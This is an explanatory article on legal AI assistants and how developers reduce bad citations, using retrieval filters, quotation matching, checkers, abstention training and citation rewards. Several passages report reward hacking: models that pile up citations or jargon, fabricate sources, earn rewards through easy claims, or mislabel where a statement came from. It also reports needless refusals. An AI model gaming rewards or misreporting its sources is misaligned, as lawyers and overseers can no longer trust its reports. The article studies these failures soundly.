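Suppose, as before, that a lawyer needs 45 minutes to find authority for a legal point but only five to check a citation. A good citation then saves her 40 minutes, and a bad one adds five. A correct answer with a bad citation doesn't help her much, because she can't know the answer is correct until she has found a source for it.

For a brief with 40 such points, she would need 30 hours without the assistant. With it, she would need three hours and 20 minutes to check the citations and an hour and a half to replace two bad ones. She would still save about 25 hours, so the tool is worth using despite a few wrong sources.

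The assistant saves less time when sources take longer to check. If she has to read a long opinion and find out how later courts have treated it, checking might take 30 minutes instead of five. A good citation then saves only 15 minutes, while a bad one adds 30, so each bad citation cancels the savings from two good ones. If a third of the citations were bad, the assistant would save no time.

Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which the more efficient AI makes the work, the more reason lawyers have to verify it by hand, often leaving little net benefit. Whether this happens depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. A lawyer can catch a wrong clause number in a short lease in a few minutes. The problem is much worse in legal research, because checking an assistant's citations doesn't reveal what it left out. If an assistant saves a lawyer 30 hours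 of research and gives her 40 citations, she can check all 40 and still not know what is missing. To find out, she would have to repeat the research and spend the 30 hours after all.

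## Building and training assistants to keep to the documents

An assistant saves a lawyer more time if it makes fewer bad citations. Developers can reduce bad citations before the model receives any text, while it writes, after it drafts, and during training. Most of their methods make the cited text more likely to support the claim, but do much less to ensure that the text has legal force or that the model based the claim on it.

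### Narrowing the search

A system can label each document with the client, the address, the date and whether the parties signed it. For a question about one tenant's notice period, it would then search only her signed lease and its amendments. This excludes a neighbour's lease and superseded drafts, whose clauses are too similar to the right one for a search by meaning to tell apart. Prior and colleagues recommend treating the date of a statute in the same way.

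An assistant that searches the right documents can still fail to cite the right provision. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on citing Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act. The best version, which combined extra training with a search of the Act, could not invent a provision. But its citations exactly matched the correct ones on only 13 of 27 questions, mainly because the search missed the right provision. With so few questions, its lead over the other versions could be due to chance.

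The filter also depends on its labels. If a paralegal files the draft as "signed", the system will search it.

### Quoting before writing

An assistant can first copy out the relevant passages, then write its answer from those passages alone. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which answers questions about research papers, skips the second step. Its model, instructed to "never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text", returns exact passages from each document, or an empty list if the document contains nothing relevant.

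An assistant that quotes a clause word for word can't mislead a lawyer by paraphrasing it badly, but it can still quote the wrong passage or leave out an exception. When it quotes a judgment exactly, the passage may be an argument that the court rejected.

Quoting first should make the model more likely to use the documents, but doesn't guarantee it. If the model would have answered 45 days without the documents, it may pick out a passage with that figure. This would also be post-rationalization, but at the earlier step of choosing quotes.

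### Citations that software can match

A span-level citation identifies the exact words that are supposed to support a claim. A program can then search the document for those words and reject the citation if they are missing, which catches invented quotations quickly and with little computation.

Legal quotations need a more flexible check than a plain text search. Xu and colleagues found that a model often joined the opening words of a Canadian provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text in between. This can be a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a plain text search would flag the result as invented. Their program therefore accepts a quotation if every fragment appears word for word in the Act. This looser rule can let a misleading quotation through. If a lease allows the tenant to leave "on 45 days' notice, if the landlord consents, or on 90 days' notice",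 a quotation could omit the landlord's consent and still pass, because each remaining fragment appears in the lease.

Even an exact quotation may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording, and another model judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. When they supported only part of it, the judge searched the sections the answering model had read for the missing evidence.

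| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the extra search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The passage it quoted supported the aspirin and the dose, but not the twelfth week. For most models, the missing evidence was usually in the text they had read, so the problem was mainly incomplete quoting rather than invention. Telling the models to support every point helped most of them, but some points still lacked full support. Two of the researchers labelled a sample themselves, and their labels closely matched the judge's. The researchers also warn that a fully supported claim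 may be wrong if its source is out of date.

### Checking and repairing the draft

A second program can also check the finished draft. Liu and colleagues told their models to check first that the case existed, since there is no point in checking a quotation from a case that doesn't. Verma's stricter instructions also made the model confirm that any quoted words appeared on the cited page. In their tests, such checkers still missed errors and flagged good citations.

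The system also needs a rule for claims that the documents don't support. It can search again, narrow the claim or delete it. Repeated searching roughly doubled L-MARS's low citation score. In LegalCiteTrust, revision improved the citations but removed about half the cases. Deleting only the citation is the worst choice, because the unsupported claim stays in the answer.

The medical study suggests looking first for a better quotation in the documents the model already has. If clause 14 supports "45 days" but not "in writing", the system could add clause 20, which requires writing. This lets the lawyer check the claim, although it is still post-rationalization.

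### Declining when the documents are silent

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained models to recognize when an assistant should decline. They took Butler and Butler's 100 questions on Victorian criminal law and paired each with ten passages. In half the sets, one passage supported the answer, and in the other half the researchers removed that passage and everything else on its topic, so declining was better than answering. Each model had to pick the better of two responses.

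The best version of one model picked correctly 84.9% of the time, up from 59.3% before training. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the improvement came from rewriting the examples so that good and bad responses had similar lengths. Without that step, the model trained on the same mix of data scored only 66.0%, because refusals tend to be short and the scoring was sensitive to length. The study measured how well models judge answers, so it doesn't show that an assistant trained with such a judge would refuse at the right times.

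An assistant also has to distinguish between not finding a clause and knowing that the document doesn't contain one. If it reports only that it found no notice clause in a lease, its search may have missed the clause. To say that the lease contains no notice clause, it has to read the whole lease, but that answer is much more useful because the lawyer then knows to look for a statute that sets the notice period.

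### Rewards for looking well sourced

In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward. In Khan and Bhuyan's comparison, rewarding only the correctness of answers did not make citations more faithful. Rewarding citations can also fail if the scorer checks only their format. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward of 1 when all statute citations have the right format and 0 otherwise. On its own, this reward would be the same for a correctly formatted citation to the wrong section as for one to the right section.

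In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad reward, which counted citations, legal jargon and words. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the model mostly stopped giving a yes or no. This may be partly because answers were cut off too early, since the reward favoured long answers, the software limited their length, and the yes or no was supposed to come last. They recommend rewarding only citations that a case-law database confirms, though a real case on the wrong point would still earn the reward.

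Ordinary training may have a milder version of this problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to fifteen open models. Some were base models, and others had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 41.5 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. A scorer trained only on surface features of citations preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, and it turned out to reward the number of citations. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that rewards cause the fabrication, since the models may just be following the request for citations.

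### Rewards for support and for using the text

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) reward the answer and the citation together. A correct statement earns 0.5, a correct citation adds 0.5, and an incorrect citation subtracts 0.5. If the correct answer is 45 days and the source is clause 14, an assistant that answers "45 days" would earn 1 for citing clause 14 and 0 for citing clause 9. A second stage adds a reward for declining to answer when the documents don't contain the answer.

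The overall score was the average of correctness, citation quality and appropriate refusals. It rose by 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 for models that don't. The gains were uneven, and one small model's correctness score on one dataset fell from 62.5 to 51.3.

*MCite-RL* (2026) reports that rewarding only the answers in training raised citation precision slightly, and that a reward for citations raised it further. This is compatible with Khan and Bhuyan's result, because a model can get better at choosing supporting sources without becoming more likely to cite the ones it used.

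If the lease and the model's memory both give 45 days, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) therefore offers 99,094 training examples with supplied text altered to contradict common knowledge. A developer could similarly change clause 14 of the lease to 52 days and reward only the answer "52 days".

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 10,000 synthetic questions, some with altered texts. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on eleven tasks from 47.7 to 70.3. Some tasks required the exact expected wording, so part of the gain came from learning to answer briefly. On a more lenient measure, the score still rose from 57.4 to 73.6. Replacing the altered texts with true ones reduced the gain. When the researchers rewarded only short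 correct answers, the model learned to copy pieces of the text even when the task called for full sentences.

A drawback of this training is that a model that learns to follow an altered lease will also follow a lease with a typing error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that adding a reward for faithfulness to the supplied text substantially improved results on altered facts, with only a small loss of accuracy on other questions.

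None of these rewards directly tests whether the model cited the passage it used. Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, planting words from an answer in another passage during training and lowering the reward if the citation moves to that passage. A model might learn to ignore planted words without learning to cite the passage it used.

### Earning the reward with easy claims

Suppose an answer about the lease makes four claims. Three are easy, such as the date of the lease, and have good citations. The model gives no citation for the fourth, which is about whether a statute overrides clause 14. If the reward depends only on cited claims, the answer gets full marks.

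*DR Tulu* (2025) guards against this by giving zero to an uncited claim that needs a citation. If the reward is the average over all claims, the answer now scores 3 out of 4. But the model could still raise its score to 3 out of 3 by leaving out the hard claim, or to 9 out of 10 by adding six more easy ones.

The reward that Sim and colleagues use may also discourage difficult citations. If a citation has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is:

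0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5

Under the published formula, a missing citation seems to score zero. If so, the model scores highest by citing only when a citation is more likely to be right than wrong. This is sensible for an assistant that can't search again, but it leaves the hardest claims without sources.

A lenient judge can also reward unsupported details. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), structure accounts for 40% of the citation reward, and the judge may label a statement "fully supported" when the source supports most of its information. An assistant could earn full marks for stating "45 days' written notice" when the clause it cites requires 45 days' notice but doesn't mention writing.

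The best answer to the problem so far is to reward evidence only when it leads to a correct answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, split complex research questions into the facts needed to answer them. A fact counts only if the cited pages support it and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The reward is roughly:

0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × evidence score

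"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the evidence score compares the answer with the best-evidenced attempt at the same question. A correct answer with half as much evidence as that attempt earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0, however well sourced.

On a set of questions with about ten such facts each, the larger of the two models they trained established an average of 4.5 before this training. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered the average to 4.0, while training with the combined reward raised it to 5.2. When the researchers removed the connection requirement for the smaller model, it learned to collect supported facts unrelated to the answer, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

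A model can earn a citation reward by making easy claims unless the reward also covers the rest of the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* covers the rest by using artificial questions whose steps are known in advance, but open legal questions don't come with a list of steps.

### One answer, six safeguards

The tenant's file contains the signed lease and the superseded draft, and clause 14 requires 45 days in both. The table shows what each safeguard would do if the assistant answered "45 days" and cited the draft. For comparison, it also shows the easier case, in which the assistant gave the same answer but cited the signed lease's repairs clause.

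| Safeguard | Stops the citation to the draft? | Stops the citation to the repairs clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Search only signed documents in force | Yes, if the labels are right | No |
| Quote before writing | No, the draft contains the words | Probably, since the clause has no notice period to quote |
| Match the quotation by software | No, the words match | Only if the citation must include a quotation for the 45 days |
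| Check the claim against the cited text | No, the text supports it | Usually |
| Decline when the documents are silent | No, the draft gives an answer | No |
| Train for support and use of supplied text | No, the draft would earn the reward | Makes it less likely |

Only the search filter excludes the draft. If somebody has mislabelled it as signed, it passes every later safeguard, because each of them only compares one text with another. A developer could add protection by giving the checker the date, the signature page and any other version of the clause in the folder. The citation could also include the document's status, such as "draft of 3 March, unsigned", so the lawyer could see the problem without opening the file.

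All six safeguards would also miss a later amendment that nobody had filed.

### What the safeguards cost

Stricter assistants decline to answer more often, sometimes without good reason. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and the models did so on 15% to 52% of questions. On one dataset, the original model declined 37% of questions and one of the search agents declined 52%, although both had the same passages. Either the agent declined questions it could have answered, or the original model answered some it shouldn't have. Training can also make a model decline too rarely. One of Sim and colleagues' models answered almost no questions before training and all of them afterwards.

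In a lease review, refusals are often worth accepting. If an assistant declines to answer on 30 of 200 leases and a lawyer needs five minutes to read each one, she spends two and a half hours on them, compared with almost 17 hours to read all 200. She saves that time only if the other 170 answers are reliable.

Extra searches and checks take time too. In *Chaining the Evidence*, agents trained with the evidence reward searched more as training went on, while those trained only on correct answers searched less. A slower answer matters little in a review that can run overnight, but it is a nuisance to a lawyer on the phone with a client.

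Restricting an assistant to the documents does the most harm when the file is incomplete or wrong. An assistant confined to the tenant's file couldn't warn her that a new statute might override clause 14, even if the model had learned about the statute in training.

### Labelling statements by origin

A developer can let the assistant use its general knowledge as well as the file, and have it label each statement by origin. *How Do LLMs Cite?* takes this approach, instructing the model to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, if the document is irrelevant.

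Despite such instructions, the model sometimes cited irrelevant documents, so a source label that it writes itself is poor evidence of where a statement came from. The researchers removed nine of 13 irrelevant citations by weakening some of the model's internal components, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

Companies' public descriptions of their aims need the same caution. In an Above the Law article, Nicole Stone of Wolters Kluwer recommends retesting a tool after every model update, because restrictions that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. She also recommends having a person open the citations, since an automated test will probably pass an answer whose citations only look genuine. This is good advice, but the article includes no figures for how often her company's products decline to answer when they should.

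A more reliable label would describe whether a source supports the statement instead of where the model got it, because software can check support. The assistant could write: "Clause 14 requires 45 days [quotation found in the signed lease]. A statute may set a different period [no source in this file]." These labels show the lawyer which statement she can check in the file and which one she has to research. They don't show whether the model used clause 14 for the first statement or relied on memory for the second.

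For questions about what documents contain, such as a review of 200 leases, it is better to restrict the assistant to the documents. General knowledge adds little there, and a figure from the training data can appear in place of a lease's unusual term. For legal research or advice, it is better to allow general knowledge and label it as such, because even a warning without a source may lead the lawyer to something missing from the file. The labels have to stay attached when the lawyer copies the text into a memo or brief.
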